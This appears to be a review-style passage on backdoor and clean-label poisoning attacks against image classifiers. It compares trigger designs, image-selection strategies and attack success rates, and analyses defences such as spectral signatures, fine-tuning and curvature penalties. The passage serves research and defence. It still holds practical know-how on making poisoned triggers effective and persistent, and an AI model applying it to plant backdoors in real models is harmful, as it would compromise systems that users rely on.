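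An attacker who supplies the images for only one class can't train that network. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a network that someone else has already trained on other photographs. The method measures the average distance from each image's representation to its 50 nearest neighbours in the target class, then poisons the images with the largest distances. The table compares this with random selection on an 18-layer residual network, with 5% of the target class poisoned.

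| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random images | CIFAR-10, hard images | Traffic signs, random images | Traffic signs, hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 30.8% | 90.0% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| Blended | 28.9% | 47.7% | 36.4% | 42.6% |
| SIG | 50.3% | 81.7% | 47.6% | 51.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of images matters more than their number. The patch had a higher ASR with 250 hard images than with 1,000 random ones, where its ASR was 78.3%. Choosing hard images helps much less on German traffic signs. Signs of one type look nearly alike, so few of them may be hard. A network trained on ordinary photographs may also be bad at finding those few.

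*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of the way in which an image is hard, the number of different classes the network mistakes it for. In a first test with the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, random selection gave an ASR of 37.2%, selection by forgetting events 71.7%, and selection by the variety of mistakes 76.5%. A plausible reason for the last gain is that test images come from nine other classes. If every hard training image looks a bit like a frog, the network only has to learn to let the trigger outweigh frog features.

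In their main tests, with 500 poisoned images, combining the two measures raised the patch's ASR from 20.5% to 70.0% and Blended's from 53.4% to 70.7%. With random selection, Blended did much better than the patch, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that the patch did slightly better with the same number of images (45.0% against 37.6%). The design of the patch may explain the difference. Wu, Lu and colleagues used a plain black patch and report that black-and-white patterns work significantly better, which would make sense if clean images vary less in fine contrast than in brightness.

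### A trigger that resembles the target class

Narcissus changes the trigger instead of the images. The attacker looks for one pattern δ that makes a substitute network more confident in the target class when added to images of that class:

δ = the pattern that minimises the total loss of f(x + δ) for the target label, over target-class images x

In the poisoned training images, the trigger may change each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. The substitute network f trains on unrelated photographs and then briefly on the target class, so the attacker needs no images from the victim's other classes. At test time, the attacker makes the trigger three times as strong.

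Zeng and colleagues report an attack success rate of 97.4% on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned bird images, compared with 3.2% for the label-consistent attack. They report 85.8% on Tiny ImageNet with 50 poisoned images, and 99.9% on a set of 12,454 photographs of faces with three. They argue that earlier triggers were unrelated to the target class, so a network needed many examples to connect the two.

By the formula above, this trigger should be at a disadvantage, because it makes the poisoned images even easier to classify, so each of them has less effect on training. Its advantage must come from the features that the network learns from clean images, which already respond to the trigger. If those features make the trigger contribute 3 points, poisoning has to add only a little more than 1. In Li and Liu's theory, the response also grows faster if the network already responds to the trigger.

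A trigger doesn't need to resemble the target class, though. Yang and colleagues' one-pixel checkerboard worked with 20 correctly labelled images, despite having no connection with any class. The small updates from training on clean-label images can apparently be enough for a model to learn an unusual pattern.

Other researchers have measured lower success rates for Narcissus. Nguyen and colleagues got 56.2% with 25 random images from CIFAR-10. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 50% with 500 images when the trigger was limited to 16 out of 255 at test time as well, and 92% with settings closer to the original. Much of the published ASR therefore seems to depend on the stronger test trigger.

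### What a clean-label trigger has to do

Yu and colleagues also prove limits on the errors of a model trained on clean-label poison. In this section, π is the share of the target class that the attacker poisons. For clean images, with terms that shrink as the training set grows left out, the limit is

error on clean images ≤ (4 − 2π)/(1 − π) × error on the poisoned training set

The factor is 4.2 when the attacker poisons a tenth of the class and 22 when the attacker poisons nine tenths. It becomes infinite when the class has no clean examples left, as one would expect from the experiments of Turner and colleagues. The trigger affects the limit only through the training error.

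Triggered images are harder to account for, because the only ones in the training set come from the target class. A model could fit every poisoned bird image and still not respond to the trigger on a truck. Yu and colleagues rule this out with three conditions that compare the poisoned model F with a model G trained on clean data.

- On triggered images of the target class, G gives the target class an average probability of at most ε.
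- The triggers for images of other classes are distributed much like those for the target class. A number λ measures the mismatch and equals 1 if every image gets the same trigger.
- Poisoning changes the model's output for the target class by about the same amount whether the model sees the trigger alone or the trigger on an image. The average difference is at most τ.

With L for the average loss on the poisoned training set, the limit then has the form

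error on triggered images ≤ constant × λ × (L/π + terms that grow with ε, τ and λ)

plus terms that normally vanish as the training set grows. The proof follows the change in the model's output. G gives triggered birds almost no chance of being birds, and F has learned that they are, so poisoning must have raised that probability by nearly 1. By the third condition, it raised the probability by nearly as much for the trigger alone. By the second, the same holds for the triggers that go on trucks. Applying the third condition again shows that F classifies a truck with the trigger as a bird.

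The first condition restates the table's argument. If a trigger hides the bird from a clean model, the poisoned images can exert a large push during training. But the condition can't be necessary, because Narcissus works with a trigger that does the opposite and makes G more confident in the bird.

The third condition assumes much of what the theorem is meant to prove, namely that the response to the trigger carries over from one image to another. Yu and colleagues argue that this condition holds for shortcuts, patterns so simple that even a linear classifier could use them to separate poisoned images from clean ones. Their proof requires further assumptions about the network.

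#### Testing the conditions

Yu and colleagues built a trigger with two parts. The upper left corner contains a shortcut that looks similar in every image. The rest contains an adversarial perturbation, computed separately for each image to push it away from its own class. Computing it separately matters because a fixed pattern that pushed birds away from "bird" would probably also push triggered trucks away from "bird" at test time.

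The table shows their results for five triggers on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and a limit of 16 out of 255. The first measure is a clean model's loss on the true class of triggered images, which should be high. The second is the loss of a small network trained to tell triggered images from clean ones, which should be low. A failed attack scores about 10% here.

| Trigger | Clean model's loss | Loss when separating triggered from clean | ASR |
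|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random noise | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
| One adversarial pattern for all images | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% |
| Separate adversarial pattern for each image | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Shortcut only | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Shortcut and adversarial pattern combined | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% |

Neither property is enough alone, which supports the theory. The combination also beat seven published clean-label attacks, which reached between 23% and 75% under the same limit. That comparison favours the new attack, because Yu and colleagues had to restrict several of the others to a limit they weren't designed for. With twice the limit, fixed random noise reached 99%. Strong noise hides the object and is easy to detect, so it meets both conditions without optimisation.

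Another of their experiments separates learning a trigger from giving it enough weight. They showed the poisoned model the trigger alone, on a black background. With a limit of 8 out of 255 and 500 poisoned images, an 18-layer residual network assigned 92% of these patterns to the target class, but the ASR on real photographs was only 33%. The network had apparently learned the trigger but gave more weight to the objects in the photographs. This is the failure to expect when correctly labelled images stop strengthening the trigger's influence too early in training. However, the target class was "aeroplane", and a clean model might also classify a nearly blank picture as an aeroplane in an empty sky. Running the same test on a clean model would show whether it does.

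### Backdoor or adversarial perturbation?

A trigger that resembles the target class might work without any poisoning. Seddik and Seddik's formulas include this case. For a model trained on clean data, the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class is

Φ(−S − αTρ)

As before, S measures how far apart the classes are, and αT is the trigger strength in standard deviations of the clean images. The new quantity ρ is the cosine of the angle between the trigger and the direction from the target class to the other class, after rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction. A negative ρ means the trigger points towards the target class.

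With S = 1.5 and αT = 3, the clean model assigns 6.7% of triggered images to the target class when ρ = 0, the same as its ordinary error rate. The share rises to 11.5% at ρ = −0.1 and 50% at ρ = −0.5. For any negative ρ, it rises to 100% as the trigger gets stronger. Seddik and Seddik say that this effect is not a backdoor, so their scaling laws cover only triggers with ρ = 0.

The obvious way to measure the backdoor's contribution is to apply the same test trigger to a poisoned model and a clean one, then subtract the clean model's ASR from the poisoned model's. If the attack in the last example had an ASR of 90%, poisoning would account for 40 percentage points. The clean model should be tested with the trigger at full test strength, which for Narcissus is three times the training strength, because a stronger trigger is also a stronger adversarial perturbation. The clean-model losses in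 the table above can't replace this test because they measure how often a trigger stops the model from recognizing the true class, not how often the model chooses the target class.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is a useful control for Narcissus, although they designed it for another purpose. They added Narcissus triggers to 25 CIFAR-10 images in each run and changed only which images they used.

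| Poisoned images | ASR |
|---|---|
| Easy | 13.1% |
| Random | 56.2% |
| Hard | 89.7% |

A trigger that worked purely as an adversarial perturbation would do about equally well in all three rows. Unless poisoning easy images weakens the trigger, its resemblance to the target class can account for at most 13 points, and poisoning accounts for the remaining 77 in the last row. The result also shows that a trigger resembling the target class still has to be reinforced by training. When the poisoned images are already easy to classify and the trigger makes them even easier, the network has almost no error to correct, so it learns little from the trigger.

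Yu and colleagues' defence tests are consistent with this. After they fine-tuned a model on clean images, Narcissus had an ASR of 10%, no better than a failed attack. A fine-tuned model isn't quite the same as one that never saw the poison, but a strong adversarial perturbation should still have had some effect on it. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, say their trigger's features are as persistent as the class's real features, so removing them damages clean accuracy. The two results may be compatible, since Yu and colleagues didn't strengthen the trigger at test time.

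Inside a poisoned model, every successful small trigger is an adversarial perturbation, so the distinction between the two depends on what a clean model would do. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) computed perturbations that made a model misclassify images, without specifying the wrong class. On clean models, the wrong answers were spread evenly over the classes. On models with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40% of the perturbed images were classified as the target class. Perturbed images also concentrated in the target class when the triggers were patches, overlays or reflections. Inside the network, the perturbed images had representations close to those of triggered images, even though the computation never used the trigger.

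Mu and colleagues explain this by proving, for a linear classifier with an additive trigger, that a large part of the perturbation must lie along the trigger. By their formula, if the classifier separates the clean images by a wide margin, that part is at least 38% of the perturbation's length, compared with roughly 2% for a typical random direction in CIFAR-10. Poisoning thus creates a direction in which the model is easy to fool, and a search for weak points tends to find it. But under the same formula, the angle between the perturbation and the trigger can be as large as 67.5°, so the result doesn't justify Mu and colleagues' description of the two as very similar.

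## How trained networks represent different triggers

A corner patch and a composite trigger can both reach an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%, yet the same defence can remove the first backdoor almost completely and leave the second nearly intact. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 14 attacks against 12 defences and tried to explain such differences by two properties of the trained network, which they call orthogonality and linearity.

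### Orthogonality and linearity

The gradient of the loss on a batch of images is the direction in which a change of the weights raises that loss fastest. A backdoor is orthogonal if the gradient for triggered images is nearly perpendicular to the gradient for clean images, so that learning one task hardly disturbs the other. (Seddik and Seddik use the word differently, for a trigger that has no overlap with the class difference.)

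Zhang and colleagues treat training as two tasks in sequence, because the network usually learns the backdoor within a few epochs and the clean task more slowly. Let θ_b be the weights at the end of the backdoor phase. Near θ_b, they approximate the network's output by a straight line:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ − θ_b)

If the clean phase moves the weights perpendicular to ∇f for every triggered image, the last term is zero and the network's output on those images stays the same. This is the paper's persistence theorem. A second version allows imperfect orthogonality and limits the backdoor's loss after the clean phase to twice its earlier loss plus twice the average squared change in the output. That change can be large only if the clean and backdoor gradients overlap.

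A backdoor is linear if a single hyperplane captures it, with the triggered behaviour on one side. The argument for linearity relies on ReLU neurons, which respond linearly to positive inputs. A trigger drives the neurons it activates to very high values, well inside this linear range. To measure linearity, Zhang and colleagues picked the 3% of neurons that contributed most on triggered images, added noise to their inputs and scored how well a linear regression predicted the change in their outputs, with 1 being a perfect fit.

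The table shows their results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the attack success rate (ASR) after neural attention distillation (NAD), a defence that fine-tunes the model to imitate a clean model's attention patterns. The angle in the bottom row is presumably between two batches of clean images.

| Attack | Angle after 10 epochs | Angle after 100 epochs | Linearity after 100 epochs | ASR | ASR after NAD |
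|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 72° | 79° | 0.99 | 100% | 0.9% |
| Blended | 61° | 73° | 1.00 | 100% | 2.2% |
| WaNet | 62° | 65° | 0.82 | 99% | 1.3% |
| Composite | 40° | 43° | 0.68 | 94% | 93.9% |
| No attack | 31° | 42° | 0.47 | – | – |

The composite attack stands out because its trigger consists of ordinary image content, so the network needs the same features to classify clean images. Zhang and colleagues argue that a defence therefore can't isolate the weights that serve the backdoor. This is plausible, and the overlap in features also explains the low linearity score. Clean images activate the same neurons to varying degrees, so many of these neurons are probably close to their activation threshold, and a little noise pushes them across it.

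#### Does orthogonality explain persistence?

Zhang and colleagues count angles of about 70° as orthogonal, citing *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021). But that paper, which studies how networks forget old tasks while learning new ones, compares its angles with 90°. An 18-layer residual network has about 11 million weights, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always within a tenth of a degree of perpendicular. Two gradients at 70° have a cosine of 0.34, which is far more similarity than chance would produce. Only seven of the 13 attacks Zhang and colleagues measured reached even 70°.

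An angle below 90° also shouldn't make the network forget the backdoor. By the formula that Mirzadeh and colleagues use, a small training step of size η on clean images changes the backdoor's loss by about

−η × (clean gradient · backdoor gradient)

For angles below 90° this is negative, so training on clean images also reduces the backdoor's loss. The persistence theorem doesn't account for this because it squares the change in output, which removes the difference between changes that help the backdoor and changes that harm it. The composite backdoor persisted at 43°, and a BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 100% at 47° in a network with Softplus activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The formula holds only for small steps, and these angles are based on average gradients, but it explains both results better than orthogonality does.

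A more basic problem with the two-task picture is that the poisoned images stay in the training set, so the network can keep relearning them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training on the poisoned dataset for 10 epochs and then on clean images alone for 100. The patch still had an ASR of 100%. This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive ordinary training, but NAD also trains on clean images, and it nearly eliminated the same patch. By the theorem, the most orthogonal backdoors should be the hardest to remove this way.

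The straight-line approximation holds in the lazy regime, which requires extremely wide networks. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested the regime's predictions by training increasingly wide networks on several tasks. The weights still changed a lot at widths beyond those used in practice, so the approximation probably doesn't describe an ordinary image classifier over a whole training run.

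#### How reliable are the angles?

The angle depends on the network's depth and which classes the trigger works on, as well as on the trigger itself. With the same patch and an ASR of at least 99%, the angle rose from 60° to 76° as the network grew from four convolutional layers to eight. It fell to between 47° and 50° when Zhang and colleagues trained the patch to work on only one source class, which forces the network to combine the patch with that class's ordinary features. Raising the poison fraction from 1% to 50% changed the patch's angle by only about 2°.

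Two experiments with seemingly identical settings gave angles of 60° and 74° for the warp without WaNet's special training recipe, so the 8° difference between Blended and WaNet in the table could easily be noise. The composite attack's angle is low enough to be a real exception.

The angles also don't predict which backdoors survive a defence. Four attacks kept an ASR above 90% after NAD:

- the composite attack, at 43°
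- Reflection, which overlays a picture like a reflection in glass, at 61°
- SIG, at 72°
- LIRA, which adds faint noise from a trained generator, at 73°

Three other attacks with angles between 62° and 65°, including WaNet, fell below 5%. LIRA even has a perfect linearity score. Peinemann and colleagues class the orthogonality result among those that give no bounds on attack success, which seems right. Defenders can learn little about a defence from whether it removes a BadNets patch. A fair test should include a composite trigger and one that works on only one source class.

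### How different pixel changes become one signal

Zhang and colleagues gave SIG, which adds the same stripes to every image, a linearity score of 0.77, and ISSBA, whose noise varies between images, a score of 1.00. One would expect SIG to have the more linear backdoor, because it adds the same vector each time. The way linearity was measured may partly explain the result. A ReLU network is exactly linear for any change too small to switch a neuron on or off, so the score depends on the amount of noise.

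Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested linearity more directly by changing the network's representations and observing how its behavior changed. At each layer of a backdoored transformer, they subtracted each image's representation without the trigger from its representation with the trigger, then averaged the differences across images to get one direction for that layer.

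In 33 models with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%, adding this direction to the representations of clean images made the model assign an average of 93.7% of them to the target class. Altering the weights so that no layer could output anything along the direction reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one clear failure was Blended on CIFAR-100. Finding the direction requires knowing the trigger, so this isn't a practical defence, but it is strong evidence that most backdoors work through a single direction.

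The direction forms at different depths for different triggers. A vision transformer has a token for each image tile and an extra token that collects information for its final decision. For fixed triggers such as patches and overlays, adding the average direction to all these tokens works from the earliest layers. For triggers that vary between images, such as WaNet, it works fully only after several layers. This is expected if WaNet's average pixel change is close to zero, because the early layers must then learn to turn many different pixel changes into a common signal.

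Once the network has learned the trigger, the signal from WaNet, ISSBA and BppAttack reaches the decision token in earlier layers than the signal from fixed triggers does (around layer 5 or 6 of 12 for ISSBA). Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can recognise a slight disturbance separately in each tile, whereas an overlay looks different in every tile and needs a different detector for each.

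#### Backdoors in the weights

The two studies have conflicting results on which backdoors can be detected from a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell backdoored convolutional networks from clean ones by their weights, using 30 backdoored and 30 clean models for each attack. When comparing a random backdoored model with a random clean one, the classifier rated the backdoored model as more suspicious 100% of the time for the patch, 84% for Blended and 62% for WaNet. They attribute this order to linearity.

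Karayalçin and colleagues found nearly the reverse in transformers. Their detector looks for early layers whose weights align unusually well with the output for one class. WaNet and BppAttack were easy to detect, ISSBA was borderline, and the method failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. The detectors and architectures both differed, so neither order can be a general ranking of triggers. A defender screening models by their weights would have to test the method on several kinds of trigger for each architecture.

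### Is a trigger different from an ordinary feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nothing in a dataset shows that a trigger was planted, although most defences treat poisoned images as outliers. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model's predictions then shifted towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A dataset in which cats wear hats could also arise by accident.

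Some natural features act as triggers without any attack. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to an image makes CIFAR-10 models likely to predict "deer". Without some assumption about the data or the attack, an algorithm can't tell a planted pattern from a natural one. This argument is strongest for clean-label attacks, because dirty-label attacks leave wrong labels that a defender could find.

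#### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues' own defence rests on the assumption mentioned earlier, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as anything that an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with the feature, measured as the margin in favour of the image's label, when exactly k training images have it. The model mustn't have trained on the image being tested. The feature's strength at k is

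g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed much more than one more photograph containing grass helps it recognise grassy scenes, so the breed is the stronger feature. The assumption compares the trigger only with features that appear in the same number of training images.

One method for finding an unknown trigger trains 100,000 models for each attack, each on a random half of the training set. For every image, it fits a linear formula that predicts a model's output on that image from which training images the model saw. The weights estimate how much each training image helps the model classify that image. Poisoned images help one another because they share the trigger, so the method looks for a group whose members help one another much more than other images do. An exact search would take far too long, so the method runs many approximate searches,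 removes the 10% of images that appear most often in the groups, and retrains the model.

They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For three of these tests, the table shows the share of triggered images that the final model assigned to their true class. One competing method, inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), assumes that poisoned images don't improve accuracy on clean ones. Another, spectral signatures, is explained below.

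| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 5% of the whole training set | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Clean-label, with adversarial perturbations | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, without perturbations | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method worked in all eight tests, but it requires training 100,000 models, and ISPL did slightly better in six of the tests without them. The new method had a clear advantage only on the clean-label attack without perturbations, where the poisoned images look most like ordinary data. It reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, probably in part because it discards at least a tenth of the training set.

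The first row also shows a weakness in the definition of strength. A random half of that training set contains about 1,235 poisoned images, far more than the network needs to learn the trigger, so one more makes no difference and the trigger's strength is almost zero. In that test, the strength scores separated poisoned from clean images only slightly better than guessing. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the separation was nearly perfect. (They doubled the share of images removed in this test to 20%.) A very effective trigger can therefore look weak when there are many poisoned images, so a defender using this method should try subsets of several sizes.

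### Other patterns that reach the same region

If a backdoor depends on one internal direction, patterns other than the original trigger might activate it. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for such alternative triggers. For each image, they computed a small change that made the model choose the target class and moved the representation in the same direction as the original trigger does. No colour value could change by more than 32 out of 255.

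On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, the search succeeded on 92% to 100% of images, depending on the original trigger. NAD reduced the original triggers' ASR to between 7% and 10%, but alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 85% of images. BAN, a newer defence that fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, gave similar results. Abad and colleagues conclude that current defences break the link between one pattern and the target class but leave the backdoor in place.

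The experiments don't quite establish this, because the search may have found ordinary adversarial perturbations. Abad and colleagues define the backdoor's region of feature space as everything the model assigns to the target class, so any successful perturbation towards that class reaches it. A search that ignored the backdoor direction did almost as well, succeeding on 98% of images for a model with a BadNets backdoor while changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. As a control, they tested clean models on images with the original triggers, but they needed to run the search itself on a clean model. If it succeeds there about as often as on a repaired model, the repaired model's remaining weakness isn't evidence of a backdoor.

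Other evidence suggests that the link between backdoors and adversarial perturbations depends on the trigger. When Abad and colleagues searched for image changes that caused any misclassification on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's target class was among the least common results. Mu and colleagues had found the opposite for WaNet. Karayalçin and colleagues' transformers assigned only about 5% of such images to the target class for WaNet and BadNets on CIFAR-100, and similar shares to some other classes.

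Perturbed images that reached the target class had moved along the backdoor direction in the middle layers for WaNet and BppAttack, but not for BadNets. This makes sense because a perturbation limited to 8 out of 255 can imitate a faint trigger but not a bright patch. Searching for small perturbations is therefore more likely to help a defender against faint triggers than against visible ones.

### Traces in the representations

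Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, showed that poisoned images can often be detected from a network's representations even when they are hard to detect from their pixels. Their defence takes the representations of all training images with a given label, finds the direction in which these vary most, and removes the images whose representations lie furthest from the average along it. After retraining, the model misclassified triggered images at a rate within 1% of a clean model's.

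A short calculation shows when this should work. If a share p of the images in a class are poisoned and their average representation lies a distance D from that of the clean ones, the gap adds

p(1 − p)D²

to the variance along the line between the two groups. For this line to become the direction of greatest variance, the added variance has to exceed the largest natural variance in the class, supposing that clean images hardly vary along the line. With 5% of the class poisoned, D has to be about 4.6 times the largest natural standard deviation. With 1% poisoned, it has to be about 10 times. The method therefore depends on there being both enough poison and a wide gap.

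An attacker who knows that a defence relies on a gap between poisoned and clean representations can try to make them overlap. Abbasi and colleagues note that defences based on clustering or distance then struggle. In Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the spectral method found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800 for most pairs of classes, even though it was given the class to examine. Zhang and colleagues found the same for the composite attack on CIFAR-10. However, SPECTRE, a version of the method that uses more robust statistics, caught 80% of the composite images while flagging under 7% of the clean ones. So the spectral method can fail even when the representations don't overlap completely.

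*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses a few clean images to identify each class's ordinary features, then suppresses those features during the search for a backdoor so that they can't hide the trigger's effect. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) calculates how far representations have to move for the model to choose each class. The poisoned class needed the smallest move in all of the paper's tests. Some class needs the smallest move even in a clean model, so the threshold for suspecting a class has to depend on the dataset.

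### Success before visibility

A trigger might also show up in how sharply the loss curves as the pixels change. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calculated this curvature for a kernel-based model. The attacker adds m nearly identical poisoned examples, and a triggered test image lies at a distance r from them. With the target label as +1, they raise its score by

Δ = e^(−r²/2ℓ²) · m/(c + m)

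where ℓ is the distance over which the model treats images as similar and c grows with the penalty on large weights. The main part of the curvature at the triggered image is

(r²/ℓ⁴) · Δ²

When ℓ = 1 and m is very large, reducing r from 1 to 0.1 increases the rise in score from 0.61 to 0.995 and lowers the curvature from 0.37 to 0.01. A triggered image very close to the poisoned examples is therefore easier to control and much harder to detect. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime and says attacks in it are provably undetectable by spectral methods.

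Two photographs with the same trigger aren't close in pixels, so in a real network their representations have to be close instead. Granziol measured distances between representations on CIFAR-10 after adding a small L-shaped trigger to 1% of the images outside the target class. The trigger reduced the distance between the average representation of each of the other nine classes and that of the target class from 5.1–6.2 to 1.1–1.8. A clean target-class image is typically about 2.2 from the target-class average.

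The triggered images are clearly close to the target class but may still be separable from it, because the figure of 2.2 combines the variation in every dimension. A shift of 1.5 in one consistent direction could be several standard deviations along that direction. The same measurements also give reason to doubt Abad and colleagues' method of identifying backdoor patterns, because if the trigger moves images towards the target class, an ordinary adversarial perturbation towards that class will probably align with the backdoor direction too.

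Granziol's proof covers the curvature at the triggered image, but a defender can also look between the clean image and the triggered one. If a trigger of length α raises the score by 1, the score's slope must be at least 1/α somewhere between the two images. A short trigger therefore always creates a steep slope, though a defender who doesn't know the trigger may not find it.

#### What the curvature showed in trained networks

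For a 110-layer residual network, Granziol computed the pixel pattern along which the average loss curves most. As the poison fraction increased, the attack success rate rose before this pattern began to resemble the trigger, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the main runs, the training code put the trigger on a new random set of images in every epoch, which an attacker can do only with control over training. With a fixed set of poisoned images, the pattern still lagged behind the attack success rate, but the trigger sometimes appeared in the pattern with the second or third highest curvature instead of the first, so a defender should inspect several patterns.

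A warp was easier to detect in this way, although it is harder to see in an image. The pattern showed a grid even with a poison fraction of 0.1%. Granziol presents this as anecdotal, but it is another sign that how easily people can see a trigger is a poor guide to how easily it can be detected in a network.

Granziol also trained networks with a penalty on steep changes in the loss, which should weaken any short trigger. The table shows the results with random cropping and flipping and with 2% of the images outside the target class poisoned.

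| Penalty | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | ASR, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | ASR, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor after 90 epochs but considerably reduced clean accuracy. Longer training recovered about four points of accuracy, but the backdoor also returned. This is hard to reconcile with Granziol's claim that the penalty and augmentation together produce networks "immune to data poisoning". Longer training doesn't clearly improve the trade-off, since 450 epochs with the strongest penalty gave almost the same accuracy and ASR as 90 epochs with the middle one.

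## What the explanations share, where they conflict and what they imply for design

No single property of a trigger explains why some attacks work better than others. The table lists the main comparisons, researchers' proposed explanation for each, what that explanation predicts, and how well the prediction has matched the results of controlled tests.

| Comparison | Explanation | Prediction | Controlled tests |
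|---|---|---|---|
| Blended beats ISSBA at low poison fractions | Consistency across images | A trigger that varies needs more poisoned images | Partial support: random flips and shrinking in training lowered one trigger's ASR from 95.6% to 86.0% |
| Nine scattered pixels beat a 3 × 3 square | Direction | Triggers work best where clean images vary least | Flynn and colleagues' sweep over eigenvectors supports the general rule, but no test separates variance from repetition for the scattered pixels |
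| A moderate training trigger beats a very strong one if the test trigger stays the same | Strength | The ASR peaks at a finite training strength | Supported in linear models and several networks |
| A one-pixel checkerboard beats SIG's broad stripes | Spatial frequency | The pattern with the most contrast between neighbouring pixels works best | Partial support: the checkerboard won, but four patterns with equal contrast scores ranged from 4% to 84% |
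| Mislabelled images beat correctly labelled ones | Competition with class features | Images whose content doesn't support the label strengthen the trigger most | Supported: 88.1% against 2.6% with the same patch and number of images |
| Networks that learn features need weaker triggers than frozen ones | Learned features | The required strength grows more slowly as the poison fraction falls | Partial support: the gap appears in real networks, but the exponents come from Gaussian data |
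| A composite trigger outlasts a patch under fine-tuning | Separation inside the network | Backdoors with gradients nearly perpendicular to the clean ones last longest | Contradicted: the composite backdoor had the smallest angle and survived |

### What effective triggers share

Except for the one based on separation inside the network, the explanations are fairly consistent with one another. A poisoned image strengthens the response to the trigger only while the network gets that image wrong, so an image whose content already supports its label adds little. The effects of different poisoned images add up only if the network responds to their triggers in similar ways. Clean images limit the response if they vary along the same direction, because a strong response would disturb their scores.

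All three effects appear in a formula in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022). A network's neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one image changes the network's output for another. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training, which is called the lazy regime.

Suppose the attacker adds one poisoned image to a clean training set. Let p be the change that the training trigger makes to that image, and a the change that the test trigger makes to another image. Both are vectors in the kernel's feature space, without the parts that lie in directions the clean images already span. The poisoned image then changes the test image's score by about

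(y − f) · ⟨p, a⟩ / ‖p‖²

Here y is the poisoned image's label, +1, and f is the score a clean model gives the image. The first factor is 2 if that score is −1, but zero if it is already +1, in which case the poison has no effect. The inner product ⟨p, a⟩ is large when the trigger has a similar effect on both images. A trigger that lies entirely in directions the clean images span has p = 0, so the model has no free direction in which to learn it.

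The model also affects whether a poisoned image influences predictions on images unlike it. Hayase and Oh compared the neural tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, in which one image's influence on another fades with distance. On trucks and deer from CIFAR-10, one optimised image achieved an ASR of 100% against the neural tangent kernel on the images used to design the attack, while ten achieved 11% against the Laplace kernel. Both kernels had a clean accuracy of 93%, so a model can be much harder to backdoor without being less accurate on clean images.

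### Where they conflict

The explanations disagree most about trigger strength. In the theories of Li and Liu, Wang and colleagues, and Seddik and Seddik, a stronger trigger works better. Flynn and colleagues found a best training strength, above which the ASR falls. In the formula above, a fainter training trigger is always better, because halving p doubles the fraction.

Most of this disagreement comes from different assumptions. The theories in which longer triggers work better assume the same trigger strength in training and at test time. If a equals p, the fraction is 1 at any length, and the advantage of a faint training trigger disappears. Flynn and colleagues find a peak because the weight penalty and the variation of clean images stop the classifier from fitting a faint trigger. Hayase and Oh's formula has no penalty and ignores every direction that clean images span, so the model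 can fit even the faintest trigger. In a three-dimensional example, their attack kept getting stronger as the training trigger shrank, and they chose a length of one millionth.

The two results seem to describe the same curve. In Peinemann and colleagues' example of a direction that clean images never use, the weight on the trigger is largest when the trigger's length is 1/√C. As C grows and the penalty matters less, this peak moves towards zero and only the falling part of the curve remains.

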